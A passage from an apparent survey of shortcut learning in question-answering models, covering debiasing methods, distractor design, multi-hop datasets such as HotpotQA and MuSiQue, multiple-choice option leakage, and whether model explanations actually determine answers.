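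To put a number on ease, Shinoda and colleagues used a description length. They split a training set into successive portions, train a new model on the portions so far, and use it to predict the next one. Let $D_k$ be the $k$-th of $S$ portions, made up of inputs $x$ and answers $y$, and let $\theta_{k-1}$ be the parameters of the model trained on all the portions before it. For the first portion, the model guesses uniformly. The length in bits is

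$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{S}\;\sum_{(x,y)\in D_k} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{\theta_{k-1}}(y \mid x)}.$$

A model that learns quickly predicts well early on, which keeps the sum small. For BERT on SQuAD questions that only one rule solves, the lengths were 4.65 kilobits for position, 4.94 for word matching and 5.75 for answer type. The gap was much larger on Natural Questions, with 6.28 for position, 12.24 for word matching and 11.76 for answer type. For RoBERTa on SQuAD, word matching had the shortest length instead.

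They also varied the share of anti-shortcut examples in training sets of fixed size, to see when a model would score equally on questions where the shortcut works and questions where it fails. The scores became equal at 70% anti-shortcut examples for the position shortcut on SQuAD. The two multiple-choice shortcuts needed more, 80% for the telltale word and 90% for word overlap. At higher shares, scores fell on the questions where the shortcut works. The two scores hardly ever became equal at any share for the word-matching and answer-type shortcuts on SQuAD.

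The 70% figure for position agrees with the earlier finding that BERT trained on all of SQuAD did not favour the first sentence, since about 68% of SQuAD's training answers are outside the first sentence.

Shinoda and colleagues conclude that easily learned shortcuts need fewer anti-shortcut examples, and that no proportion is enough for the others. But equal scores are a fair target only if the two groups of questions are equally hard. That is plausible for position, but a passage with only one date makes it easier for any reader to tell when something happened, so a model that reads well should also do better on those questions. Such differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap that remained for word matching and answer type.

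### Changing the balance of the data

In the example with 100 items, the simplest fix is to filter out 80 of the 90 items that the shortcut solves. The shortcut would then be right on only half of the remaining 20, no better than guessing between two candidates, but the training set would shrink by four fifths. The result also depends on the rule or model used to identify easy items. The Who-did-What filter used two simple rules and left in many items that a model could answer without seeing the question.

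Repeating each anti-shortcut item nine times would balance the data without discarding any, but it would add no new information and make the 10 items easier to memorise. Writing 80 new anti-shortcut items would add information but take more work. The variety of the new items also matters. Jia and Liang's misleading sentences always came last, which limited what their model learned. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* reports that later researchers put such sentences in varied places and made models significantly more robust.

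A counterfactual example is an edited copy of an item in which a small change makes a different answer correct. *COFFEQA* (2026), a method for producing question-answering data, prompts a language model to replace the original answer with a new one throughout the passage and leave everything else unchanged. In the museum passage, "Henrik Dahl" would become "Olga Berg" wherever he appears. This teaches a model to use the passage instead of its memory, but it doesn't discourage the first-name rule, which still gives the correct answer, now "Olga Berg". To work against that rule, an edit has to change who is named first or who founded which museum.

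*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes edits to the test items too. When gender is a shortcut for predicting a person's occupation, a language model swaps or removes every sign of gender in the text. Someone has to know what the shortcut is to make such edits.

### Training beside a biased model

Another repair leaves the data alone and changes the loss. Researchers first train a biased model that uses only the shortcut, for instance by showing it only part of the input. They then combine its probabilities $p_b$ with those of the main model, $p_\theta$, in what is called a product of experts:

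$$\hat p(a \mid c,q) = \frac{p_\theta(a \mid c,q)\,p_b(a \mid c,q)}{\sum_{a'} p_\theta(a' \mid c,q)\,p_b(a' \mid c,q)}.$$

Training minimises $-\log \hat p$ for the labelled answers but adjusts only the main model. At test time, the main model answers alone.

In the example with 100 items, let the biased model always give the shortcut's answer a probability of 0.9. The summed loss then depends on what the main model has learned:

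| Main model | Loss when it trains alone | Loss beside the biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Gives each candidate 0.5 | 69.3 | 32.5 |
| Gives the shortcut's answer 0.9 | 32.5 | 45.2 |
| Gives the right answer 0.9 | 10.5 | 8.0 |

Learning the shortcut cuts the loss by more than half when a model trains alone, but raises it when the model's predictions are combined with the biased model's, because the combined predictions become far too confident on the 10 items where the shortcut fails. The model can then lower the loss only by learning the intended inference or some other rule that the biased model lacks. Ko and colleagues used the same kind of method to correct for answer position, with a second model supplying the typical positions during training.

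The method depends on how well the biased model captures the shortcut. For shortcuts that nobody has identified, the survey describes using a weak model instead, with few parameters or little training, on the assumption that it will learn mostly shortcuts. If the weak model also learns some of the intended inference, the main model gets less training signal for that part.

In a variant called LearnedMixin, the main model learns how much weight to give the biased one. A related method, confidence regularisation, trains the main model to imitate a normally trained model, but with lower confidence on items that are easy for the biased model.

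### Whether removing one bias helps on other datasets

Researchers often judge such repairs by the model's score on a different dataset. Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, tested whether a better score there means the model relies less on the shortcut. They studied seven features of SQuAD questions, such as the distance between the answer and the nearest question word. For each feature, they split the test questions into two groups and measured the gap in exact match between them. To allow for chance, they resampled each group 100 times and counted only the gap between the nearer ends of the two ranges of scores. They also measured the gap for human annotators, to see how much of the model's gap came from one group being harder.

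Three debiasing methods were applied to BERT: repeating under-represented examples, LearnedMixin and confidence regularisation. Only repetition reduced the gap consistently. LearnedMixin reduced it most on average, but often lowered accuracy on SQuAD itself.

Scores on other datasets followed a different pattern. Mikula and colleagues tested the repaired models on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and AdversarialQA, the last of which contains questions written to fool existing models. Averaged over these datasets and the targeted features, F1 fell by 0.45 points with repetition and 5.31 with LearnedMixin, but rose by 2.33 with confidence regularisation. When confidence regularisation targeted the distance between answer and question words, F1 on Natural Questions rose by 7.5 points, but the gap it was meant to close grew by 1.1 points.

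So removing one bias does not reliably improve a model's results on other datasets, and those results can improve even if the model still has the bias. Mikula and colleagues attribute this to biases that the datasets share. They trained models on other datasets and measured the same gaps on SQuAD. Every bias that a model learned from SQuAD also appeared in a model trained on at least one other dataset, and all of them were stronger in the model trained on TriviaQA. If a shortcut also works on the new dataset, a model that stops using it can score lower there.

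Only training on AdversarialQA reduced every bias that exceeded the human level. This supports writing new questions designed to counter shortcuts, although Mikula and colleagues also cite evidence that models trained on such data can do worse on ordinary datasets.

On average, reducing one bias also slightly increased the others. Training took about 3.5 times as long to converge with LearnedMixin and 4 times as long with confidence regularisation. Mikula and colleagues chose the settings for these two methods using the word-distance feature, and both worked best on that feature. Tuning them separately for each bias might therefore have given better results, but it would have taken even more computation.

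### Irrelevant text and current language models

Scale helped in these experiments, but not always. The larger version of RoBERTa relied less on the biases than the smaller one. Flan-T5 (2022), trained on more than 1,800 tasks including SQuAD, came close to the human level on average. T0 (2022), a multi-task model not trained on SQuAD, relied on the biases more than the models trained specifically on SQuAD did.

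Researchers often test the language models of 2025 and 2026 for sensitivity to misleading or irrelevant text. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) sorts the text around a question into five kinds: golden, counterfactual, related, irrelevant and random. Misleading counterfactual passages are hard to use as a test for shortcuts, because a reading test should credit the answer in the passage, while a test of factual knowledge should credit the true answer.

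Adding irrelevant text to a question avoids this problem because the correct answer stays the same. For *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate-level economics problems and made a second version of each by adding a passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but was not needed. He tested 38 language models on both versions, five times each, with and without a request to explain the answer. The added passage lowered the probability of a correct answer by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it.

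Models that reason by default fell 11.4 points, from 66.5% to 55.1%, and models with no reasoning mode fell 13.9 points, from 44.3% to 30.4%. Akimitsu concludes that reasoning gives no protection, because the two drops are too close to distinguish statistically. However, the reasoning models lost 17% of their original score and the others lost 31%, so the conclusion depends partly on whether the drops are measured in points or relative to the original scores. The comparison also included only five models with no reasoning mode.

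The written explanations gave little warning of errors in the reasoning. When Akimitsu asked for an explanation, the final answer followed from the reasoning in 85.9% of responses to the original problems and 84.6% of responses to the altered ones. But the reasoning was correct in 57.9% of responses to the original problems and 45.9% of responses to the altered ones.

This is good evidence that irrelevant text affects the answers. It does not identify a shortcut as clearly as a "who" question whose passage names the wrong person first, since irrelevant text could cause errors for many reasons. The test was also not given to people, who might do worse on it too, as they did on Jia and Liang's altered passages.

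*Lost in the Noise* (2026) finds that the more closely distracting text resembles the question, the less accurate the model is and the longer it reasons, but that longer distracting text does not lengthen the reasoning. These results are consistent with models mistaking similar wording for useful information, as the word-matching systems of 2017 did. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) identifies heads whose attention to irrelevant text coincides with weaker support for the right answer.

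### Multiple-choice options without the question

Hiding the question still works as a test, and some of the newest models do surprisingly well on it. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) used 11,990 four-option questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges. One asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The right option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one is "perform various everyday transactions". Only "minor" is the law's wording, so a model that has learned the law can tell the two options apart without seeing the question.

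Ovcharov tried to filter out such items. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) only the answer options, in eight random orders, and rejected any item it got right five or more times. Haiku scored 20.4% on the 8,128 items that remained, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6 (2026), which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items without seeing the question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) scored 49.3%.

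A model can also beat 25% by habitually choosing one position. Llama 3.1 8B (2024) scored 29.2% because it chose option A 92% of the time and A was right slightly more often than the other letters. After Ovcharov subtracted the score each model's habit would produce, four of the 18 models not used in the filtering still had a sizeable advantage, and the other 14 were within about 3 points of that score. The exam had been public since 2024, and the leading models may have seen some of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced a hidden wrong option almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, and GPT-5.4 (2026) did so in 6.4%. But when the question was withheld, neither model did better on those items than on the rest. Ovcharov therefore found no evidence that memory explains their advantage, although his checks were not conclusive.

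Filtering against one model therefore did not protect the test from a stronger one. This result comes from one exam and one filtering model, and Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies. Replacing the wrong options with correct answers to other questions overcorrected. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) fell to 16.8% when it wasn't shown the question, so the right option now stood out as the one to avoid.

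Choosing the option that sounds like real law is a shortcut because it skips applying the law to the question. It still takes legal knowledge, unlike returning the first name in a passage. GPT-5.6 scored 95.8% on a sample of the filtered items when it could see the question, so this shortcut alone does not explain its score when it sees the question.

Multiple-choice options can affect a model's answers even when the question is visible. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared multiple-choice scores with scores on the same questions without options. Large models that could reason after seeing the options scored significantly higher than when they wrote their own answers. When they could reason only before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their performance without options.

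Models' written reasoning is a poor guide to whether they have used the answer options well. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), models chose among the options without seeing the question, and GPT-5 (August 2025) then read their reasoning. GPT-5 could tell which option they had chosen but found no obvious signs of whether the choice was right.

The design of the options can remove the problem. In LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, the four-option questions list several statements and offer answers such as "i and iii". These options have no legal content without the question, and GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% when Ovcharov tested them on the options alone.

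## Two-step questions answered in one step, 2018 to 2022

Some dataset designers tried to prevent shortcuts by writing questions that no single document could answer. In *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) observed that a model could answer most SQuAD questions by matching them to one sentence. They collected 112,779 questions meant to require two Wikipedia articles, so that a model would have to work something out from one article before it could use the other.

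Crowdworkers saw two paragraphs connected by a hyperlink, wrote a question that needed both, and marked the sentences that supported the answer. When the opening paragraph of one article links to another article, the subject of the second can often serve as a bridge entity. For example, Thom Yorke is the bridge entity in a question about when the singer of Radiohead was born. Crowdworkers also wrote a smaller number of comparison questions, such as which of two basketball players had played for more teams.

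Most later studies used a version of the test in which a model receives ten paragraphs. Two are the gold paragraphs, from which the crowdworker wrote the question. The other eight are distractors, which a search program picked because they shared words with the question. Yang and colleagues kept 18,089 mostly single-hop questions out of the test sets, along with 56,814 that their model answered correctly and confidently. By their manual analysis, 92.0% of the questions in the development set were multi-hop.

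### How one paragraph can be enough

The crowdworkers never saw the distractors, so they could not know which other answers a model would have to rule out. One question is about the former name of the animal that the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. According to one gold paragraph, the reserve protects bonobos, and according to the other, people used to call the bonobo the pygmy chimpanzee. But Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) point out in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* that only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal. A model can go straight to that paragraph and return the former name without finding out what the reserve protects. The same question would need both steps if the distractors described other animals with former names.

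Word matching can also make the first step unnecessary. *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019) gives the example of a question that asks in which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The reader is supposed to connect the family to the Oberoi Group, and the group to Delhi. But the sentence about the group contains "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office", so a model can find Delhi by matching words.

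### Models that read one piece at a time

To find out how common such questions were, Min and colleagues built a version of BERT that could not combine paragraphs. It read each of the ten paragraphs separately and produced an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. The final answer came from the paragraph with the lowest score. This model had an F1 of 67.08 on the validation set, while the best system then on the public leaderboard had 69.76 on the hidden test set.

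Chen and Durrett tested a model that scored each sentence separately, and counted it as right if the sentence it ranked highest contained the answer. It was right on 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice, and on 66.1% of questions in WikiHop, the part of QAngaroo built from Wikipedia. These figures somewhat overstate how many questions a one-step model could answer, because a sentence may contain several plausible answers.

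WikiHop provides a list of candidate answers for each question. A model that saw only the question and the candidates scored 59.7%, while the best full system in the comparison scored 64.8%. When a question asks for someone's employer and only one candidate is an organisation, the documents are hardly needed. Chen and Durrett then turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by adding nine randomly chosen names from the documents to each correct answer. A model without the documents scored 68.0% on this test, and one of the models with them scored 70.0%. So part of HotpotQA's difficulty came from having no list of answers to choose from.

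People could often manage with one gold paragraph too. Min and colleagues gave 200 bridge questions, the kind built around a bridge entity, to graduate students in language processing. Those who saw all ten paragraphs had an F1 of 87.37. Another group, who did not see the gold paragraph needed for the first step, had 82.06. Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand:

| Type of bridge question | Share |
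|---|---|
| Needs both steps | 27% |
| Needs one step because the distractors are weak, as with the bonobo | 35% |
| Needs one step because part of the question is redundant | 26% |
| Has only one step | 8% |
| Has a wrong or ambiguous answer in the key | 4% |

A two-step question may ask who founded Kaiser Ventures and also describe him as an industrialist and the father of modern American shipbuilding. The company had only one founder, so a model can answer by finding his name, without using the description.

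Min and colleagues' 27% is not directly comparable with Yang and colleagues' 92.0%, because the two groups counted different things. Yang and colleagues classified the reasoning that a question calls for and included comparison questions, while Min and colleagues considered only bridge questions and took the ten paragraphs into account. The single-paragraph model had more trouble with comparison questions. It did little better than chance on those that clearly needed two paragraphs, such as which of two writers was born first.

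### Distractors that fit the shortcut

Min and colleagues tested whether better distractors would reduce the problem, using the eight Wikipedia paragraphs that their single-paragraph model scored as most likely to contain the answer. The model's F1 fell from 67.08 to 46.84, but recovered to 60.10 after retraining with distractors chosen in the same way. The model still could not combine paragraphs, so it must have learned to use other cues.

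Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, wrote distractors to defeat the shortcut on each question. One question asks what the IFFHS, a football statistics body, voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. The reader should first identify the father as Peter Schmeichel, but only one of the ten paragraphs mentions such a vote, so a model can find the answer without that step. Jiang and Bansal's program copies that paragraph, changes the answer from "World's Best Goalkeeper" to "World's Best Defender", and replaces Peter Schmeichel's name with the title of an unrelated article. The copy therefore contains a false answer to the second step but doesn't contradict the true answer to the whole question. The program also adds a genuine paragraph with the borrowed title, because a model could otherwise recognise the fake by a name that appeared nowhere else.

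In a sample of 50 bridge questions, Jiang and Bansal found that 26 had a shortcut of this kind. They also checked 50 altered questions, and none of the fake paragraphs made the original answer wrong. They then compared a standard model with one of their own, which went over the question twice and learned to find the bridge entity on the first pass. The scores are exact match, and the altered test has four fake paragraphs for each gold paragraph that contains the answer:

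| Model | Ordinary training, ordinary test | Ordinary training, altered test | Altered training, ordinary test | Altered training, altered test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.3 | 26.7 | 41.6 | 37.7 |
| Standard, also trained to mark supporting sentences | 43.1 | 34.0 | 45.1 | 44.7 |
| Two-pass | 47.7 | 34.7 | 45.7 | 40.7 |
| Two-pass, also trained to mark supporting sentences | 46.4 | 32.3 | 47.1 | 46.9 |

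This is evidence about the models as well as the dataset. For 96.3% of the questions that the standard model had answered correctly but now got wrong, its new answer included text from a fake paragraph. Identifying Schmeichel's father first would have ruled out a paragraph about somebody else.

The recovery after training is harder to interpret, because the models may have learned either to take the first step or to recognise fakes. One fake describes an Indian technology company called Valencia Street Circuit Limited, which a model might reject regardless of the question. Scores on difficult distractors can rise a long way without any two-step reasoning, as they did for Min and colleagues' retrained model. When Jiang and Bansal doubled the number of fakes, the retrained models lost between 1 and 4 points.

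### Right answers to questions whose parts the model fails

Another way to check whether a model skips the intermediate step is to ask about that step separately. One HotpotQA question asks what year Guns N' Roses performed a promotional song for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. A model correctly answered 1999. When asked to name the film, it answered *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. It still answered 1999 when asked for the year of the song for *End of Days*.

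Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, tested three leading HotpotQA models on 1,000 bridge questions and on the two sub-questions that make up each one. A program split the questions, and people checked and corrected the results. Depending on the model, 49.8% to 60.4% of the full questions it answered correctly had at least one sub-question that it failed. Some of these failures were trivial, such as answering "1986 to 2013" when the expected answer was "from 1986 to 2013". Accepting such answers lowers the failure rates to between 38% and 49%.

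The most common failure was the one in the *End of Days* example, where a model got the first part wrong and the second part right. This happened on about 18% or 19% of all questions under exact match. One would expect this failure from a model that skips the bridge entity. Tang and colleagues also noticed that the wording of the second part often closely resembled the text around the answer.

Shortcuts explain the other failures less well. In a third to a half of the failing cases, depending on the model, the model got the second part wrong. That part should be easier than the whole question, because it has the same answer and names the bridge entity. The models had trained on long, two-part questions and may have been bad at short ones. If so, this may also explain some of the wrong answers to first parts, and the failure rates overstate how often the models skipped a step.

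### Disconnected reasoning

The single-paragraph models showed that a model *could* do well on HotpotQA without combining facts. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) defined "disconnected reasoning" to estimate how much of an ordinary model's score depended on combining facts. A model reasons this way if it uses each supporting fact without reference to the other and then merges the results.

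Their example asks which country became independent in the year the cold war started. One supporting fact dates the start of the cold war to 1947, and the other says that India became independent in 1947. The test has five steps:

1. Remove the cold-war fact and give the model everything else. Record its answer and its confidence.
2. Put that fact back and remove the one about India. Again record the answer and the confidence.
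3. Keep whichever answer had the higher confidence.
4. Score that answer against the key.
5. Compare this score with the model's score on the same question when it has both facts, and count the lower of the two.

If India is the only country in the text with a date of independence, the model will probably answer "India" in the first step, and with more confidence than whatever it answers in the second. It has then reached the right answer without ever having both facts in front of it. Let $F(q)$ be the F1 on question $q$ with all the text, and $F'(q)$ the F1 of the answer kept in the third step. Over $N$ questions, the part of the score that survives is

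$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\min\big(F(q),\,F'(q)\big).$$

The minimum prevents a model from earning credit for a question it answers incorrectly when given the full text. For a question with $n$ supporting facts, Trivedi and colleagues try all $2^{n-1}-1$ ways to divide the facts into two groups, and count the question if any division produces the right answer.

Trivedi and colleagues applied the test to XLNet, a language model of BERT's generation, treating each gold paragraph as one fact. XLNet had an F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA and lost only 17.5 points when the facts were kept apart, retaining about 76% of its score. An older recurrent network had an F1 of 60.2 and lost roughly the same number of points, so nearly all of XLNet's improvement was in the part of the score that did not need both facts. As a check, they also tested an XLNet that read one paragraph at a time, and its score hardly changed.

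Trivedi and colleagues attribute only the 17.5 points to reasoning over several facts. But as with other tests that hide part of the input, success with one fact does not prove that the model fails to use the other when it has both. The 76% is better understood as the share of XLNet's score that it could have earned without connecting the facts. The test can also misjudge a model that learned the date of the cold war in training, because that model can connect the two facts even when one is missing from the text. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

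Requiring models to identify the supporting evidence did not prevent shortcuts. When XLNet was trained on the separated facts, it identified the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of up to 91.2, although it was never given both paragraphs at once.

One remedy was to test whether a model detects that a fact is missing. Each question appears once with both facts and twice with one removed, and the model must classify the text each time as sufficient or insufficient to answer it. The model gets credit for its answer only if all three classifications are correct. An XLNet model trained to exploit the facts separately could reach 59.8 on the original questions but only 40.7 on this version.

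### Building questions from single steps

A longer question does not necessarily force a model to take more steps. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes $k$ steps correctly with probability $p^k$. If it skips the earlier steps, it answers the last one correctly with probability $r$. With $p = 0.8$ and $r = 0.5$, taking both steps of a two-step question succeeds 64% of the time, compared with 50% for skipping. Taking all the steps of a four-step question succeeds only 41% of the time, so skipping is better.

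In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) use this argument to set dataset designers the target of making $r$ smaller than $p^k$. They began with single-hop questions from five existing datasets, including SQuAD and Natural Questions, and looked for pairs in which the answer to one question appears in the other. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) combine to make "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

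Before accepting a pair, Trivedi and colleagues checked whether the second question needed the first. They deleted the name from the second question, leaving "Who succeeded", and gave this to trained models along with the right paragraph and nine distractors. If the models still answered Pohamba, they rejected the pair. 26.5% of the second questions passed. The first question in each pair had to be one that models could not answer without a paragraph, and 74.5% passed.

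They joined the surviving pairs into chains and branching structures of two to four steps, which crowdworkers turned into 24,814 natural questions. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, including distractors. To choose the distractors, the program removed the intermediate answers from the single-hop questions and searched with the remaining text, so for the Namibian question it would look for other successions. No single-hop question, answer or supporting paragraph from the training set appears in the test set, which makes memorised answers less useful. A second version of the dataset also includes every question with the evidence for one of its steps missing, much as in the group's earlier remedy.

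People had an F1 of 78.0 on MuSiQue, and the best model had 49.8. A model that read only one paragraph scored about 30 points lower on MuSiQue than on earlier datasets. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) introduces *2WikiMultihopQA*, which also combines facts from Wikipedia, and concludes that the dataset ensures multi-hop reasoning. People scored 83.2 on it, and the best model scored 79.8. Trivedi and colleagues think it is easy because its questions follow a limited set of hand-written rules.

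Models can score low on a dataset even if its questions don't require every step. MuSiQue has up to four steps and twice as many paragraphs as HotpotQA, and its filter deliberately kept questions that models found hard. To check whether the steps were needed, Trivedi and colleagues ran the filter again on the finished validation set, using models trained on the finished data. In this run, 79.0% of the second questions passed, a large improvement on 26.5%, but about a fifth could still be answered without the previous step.

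The filter used Longformer, a 2020 model designed for long texts, so stronger models may still find shortcuts in the questions that passed, as they did in Ovcharov's law questions. The requirement that a model be unable to answer without the paragraph is especially likely to fail, because the questions are based on Wikipedia and later language models have learned much of its content.

### When the model has to search

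HotpotQA has a second version in which the model must find its evidence among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. This can make the first step necessary again. For example, the question about the nature reserve does not mention bonobos, so a search for its words does not find the bonobo paragraph. Min and colleagues' single-paragraph model scored 38.40 with ten retrieved paragraphs and 39.12 with 500. Adding the gold paragraphs to the 500 raised its score to 53.12. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding the right paragraphs, and the shortcut still worked on many questions once those were included.

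A language-model agent that chooses its own searches has the same opportunity to skip a step. For the question about Kasper Schmeichel's father, it could search for the IFFHS vote of 1992 and reach Peter Schmeichel's page without looking up the family. A record of its searches would show that it never looked up the father's name, though it might already have known it. When a question ends in a vaguer description, such as "what government position", the agent has less to search for until it has identified the person.

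Language models now write some multi-hop questions too. *BRIEF* (2024), a paper on compressing retrieved documents for such questions, warns that these may look complex but need only one source. Its pipeline uses rules about the bridge entity to discard some of them, and also drops any question if it cannot find useful evidence for every part.

The older datasets also remain in use. *ConRAG* (2026) describes MuSiQue's 2,417 answerable validation questions and another dataset in which some questions replace two relations with one. Such a question asks for someone's paternal grandfather instead of their father's father, so its wording does not hint at the person in between. A model could still find the answer without that hint if a passage mentions only one grandfather.

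## Learning to answer and to explain without linking the two

Trivedi and colleagues' XLNet could identify the supporting paragraphs in HotpotQA without seeing both at once, so a correct list of evidence doesn't prove that a model used the evidence to find its answer. The same problem arises when a model explains its answer in sentences, because a model trained to give right answers and good explanations can learn to produce both without either depending on the other.

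### Three ways to produce an answer and an explanation

Let $x$ be the input, such as a passage and a question, $a$ the answer and $e$ the explanation. Developers have used three main arrangements:

| Arrangement | Probability of the two outputs | Possible dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs | $p(a\mid x)\,p(e\mid x)$ | Neither output can use the other |
| Answer first | $p(a\mid x)\,p(e\mid x,a)$ | The explanation can use the answer |
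| Explanation first | $p(e\mid x)\,p(a\mid x,e)$ | The answer can use the explanation |

In chain of thought, the model writes the explanation before the answer. The formulas only describe what each output *can* depend on. If the answer doesn't depend on the explanation, then $p(a\mid x,e)=p(a\mid x)$, and the third formula reduces to the first.

### Two losses added together

Training minimises the negative logarithm of these probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. In an answer-first model, each example contributes

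$$-\log p(a,e\mid x) = -\log p(a\mid x) - \log p(e\mid x,a).$$

The other two arrangements also have one term for the answer and one for the explanation. Neither measures whether the model reached the answer the way the explanation describes.

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, collected human explanations of whether one sentence follows from another, and trained models on a weighted version of this sum:

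$$L = \alpha L_{\text{answer}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{explanation}}.$$

They needed the weight $\alpha$ because the explanation's term adds up a logarithm for each of its many words, which makes it much larger than the answer's term. They tried values between 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.6 gave the best accuracy. The weight changes how much each output counts in training, but it doesn't link the answer to the explanation.

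Suppose that every training passage looks like this, and that the question always asks about the museum mentioned first:

> Henrik Dahl founded the Vessel Museum. Marta Lind founded the Northgate Museum.

A model is asked who founded the Vessel Museum. Its answer output has learned to return the first name in the passage, while its explanation output has learned to copy the sentence that shares the most words with the question. Both shortcuts give the right output on every training item.

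A better model would find the relevant sentence and take the name from it. If both models give the right answer and the right explanation a probability of 0.99 each, every item adds 0.02 to the unweighted loss of either model. The loss therefore can't tell them apart, but changing the passage can:

| Passage | Answer of the unlinked model | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| As above | Henrik Dahl | Henrik Dahl founded the Vessel Museum |
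| The two sentences change places | Marta Lind | Henrik Dahl founded the Vessel Museum |
| Only the two names change places | Marta Lind | Marta Lind founded the Vessel Museum |

In the second row, the explanation contradicts the answer. In the third, both change and still agree because each follows the passage, although neither depends on the other. Someone testing for a link between answers and explanations can easily mistake this shared response to the input for one.

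An answer-first model could avoid the contradiction by learning to copy whichever sentence contains its answer. When the two sentences change places, it would answer "Marta Lind" and explain that Marta Lind founded the Northgate Museum. The explanation would then depend on the answer but still leave out the first-name rule that produced it.

### Why explaining first does not settle it

If the explanation comes first, the answer can depend on it, but training may give the model little reason to use it. Conditional mutual information measures how much an explanation reduces the uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the input. Writing $H$ for the remaining uncertainty, and capital letters for quantities that vary across the dataset, it is

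$$I(A;E\mid X) = H(A\mid X) - H(A\mid X,E).$$

If the input fully determines the answer, $H(A\mid X)$ is zero. The second term can't be larger than the first, so it and the mutual information are also zero. The lowest possible loss on the answers is therefore the same with or without the explanation.

An explanation can still make the answer easier to compute. The numbers 347 and 86 determine their product, but a model that has already written the partial products 27,760 and 2,082 only has to add them to get 29,842. A model that can't do the whole multiplication in one step would benefit from using the partial products it has written.

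The museum question gives no such advantage. A model can copy "Henrik Dahl" from its explanation or from the start of the passage. Both are easy and work on every training item, so the loss doesn't favour either.

Even if the answer comes from the explanation, a shortcut may have determined the explanation's content. The model could use the first-name rule to start its explanation with "Henrik Dahl", complete the sentence, and then copy the name as its answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues similarly argue that a model that writes its rationale first has to predict the answer implicitly, because the rationale has to explain a particular answer.

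Real datasets complicate the argument because people sometimes disagree about the right answer. When they do, an explanation by someone who has seen the official answer carries information that the input lacks. But at test time a model writes its own explanation from the input, so the explanation can't contain more information about the official answer than the input and the model's training provide.

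Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, measured the effect of this difference. BERT received an input with an explanation and chose the answer. The explanations came either from people or from GPT-2 (2019), a language model trained to imitate the human ones. These are BERT's accuracies on e-SNLI and on a set of commonsense questions with five options each:

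| Explanations given to BERT | Commonsense questions | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8% | 89.8% |
| Human ones in training and testing | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Human ones in training, GPT-2's in testing | 25.3% | 84.4% |
| GPT-2's in the final stage of training and in testing | 46.0% | 86.6% |

After training on human explanations that nearly gave away the answer, BERT relied on explanations so heavily that it did worse with GPT-2's than with none. Further training on GPT-2's explanations made BERT more selective in using them. They then helped with the commonsense questions, perhaps because GPT-2 had information that BERT lacked, but not with e-SNLI.

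Wiegreffe and colleagues found a similar pattern with the language model T5 (2019), using a different set of explanations for the same commonsense questions. Explanations written by people raised accuracy by 19.1 points, while explanations that a model wrote without first choosing an answer lowered it by 12.8 points.

### Right labels with wrong explanations

e-SNLI builds on SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the premise implies the hypothesis, contradiction if it rules the hypothesis out, and neutral otherwise. In one pair labeled contradiction, an adult holds a stick in the premise and walks away empty-handed in the hypothesis. A crowdworker who had seen the label explained that holding a stick means using the hands.

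SNLI has a well-known shortcut. A model that sees only the hypothesis gets 67% of the labels right, because words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. Camburu and colleagues tested whether explanations have a similar shortcut by training one model to predict labels and another to write explanations, both from the hypothesis alone. On the first 100 test items, the first model got 66 labels right, but the second model's explanations scored only 6.83 out of 100, with partial credit for incomplete ones. A model can therefore learn to predict many labels from cues that would not enable it to produce the explanations.

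Camburu and colleagues' answer-first model got 83.96% of the test labels right, and a model that didn't explain its answers got 84.01%. The answer-first model labelled 80 of the first 100 items correctly, but only 34.68% of its explanations for those 80 were correct. This is compatible with shortcuts but doesn't prove that the model used them, because a model could recognise a contradiction properly and still describe it badly. Camburu and colleagues had also chosen this model's settings for accurate labels, not good explanations.

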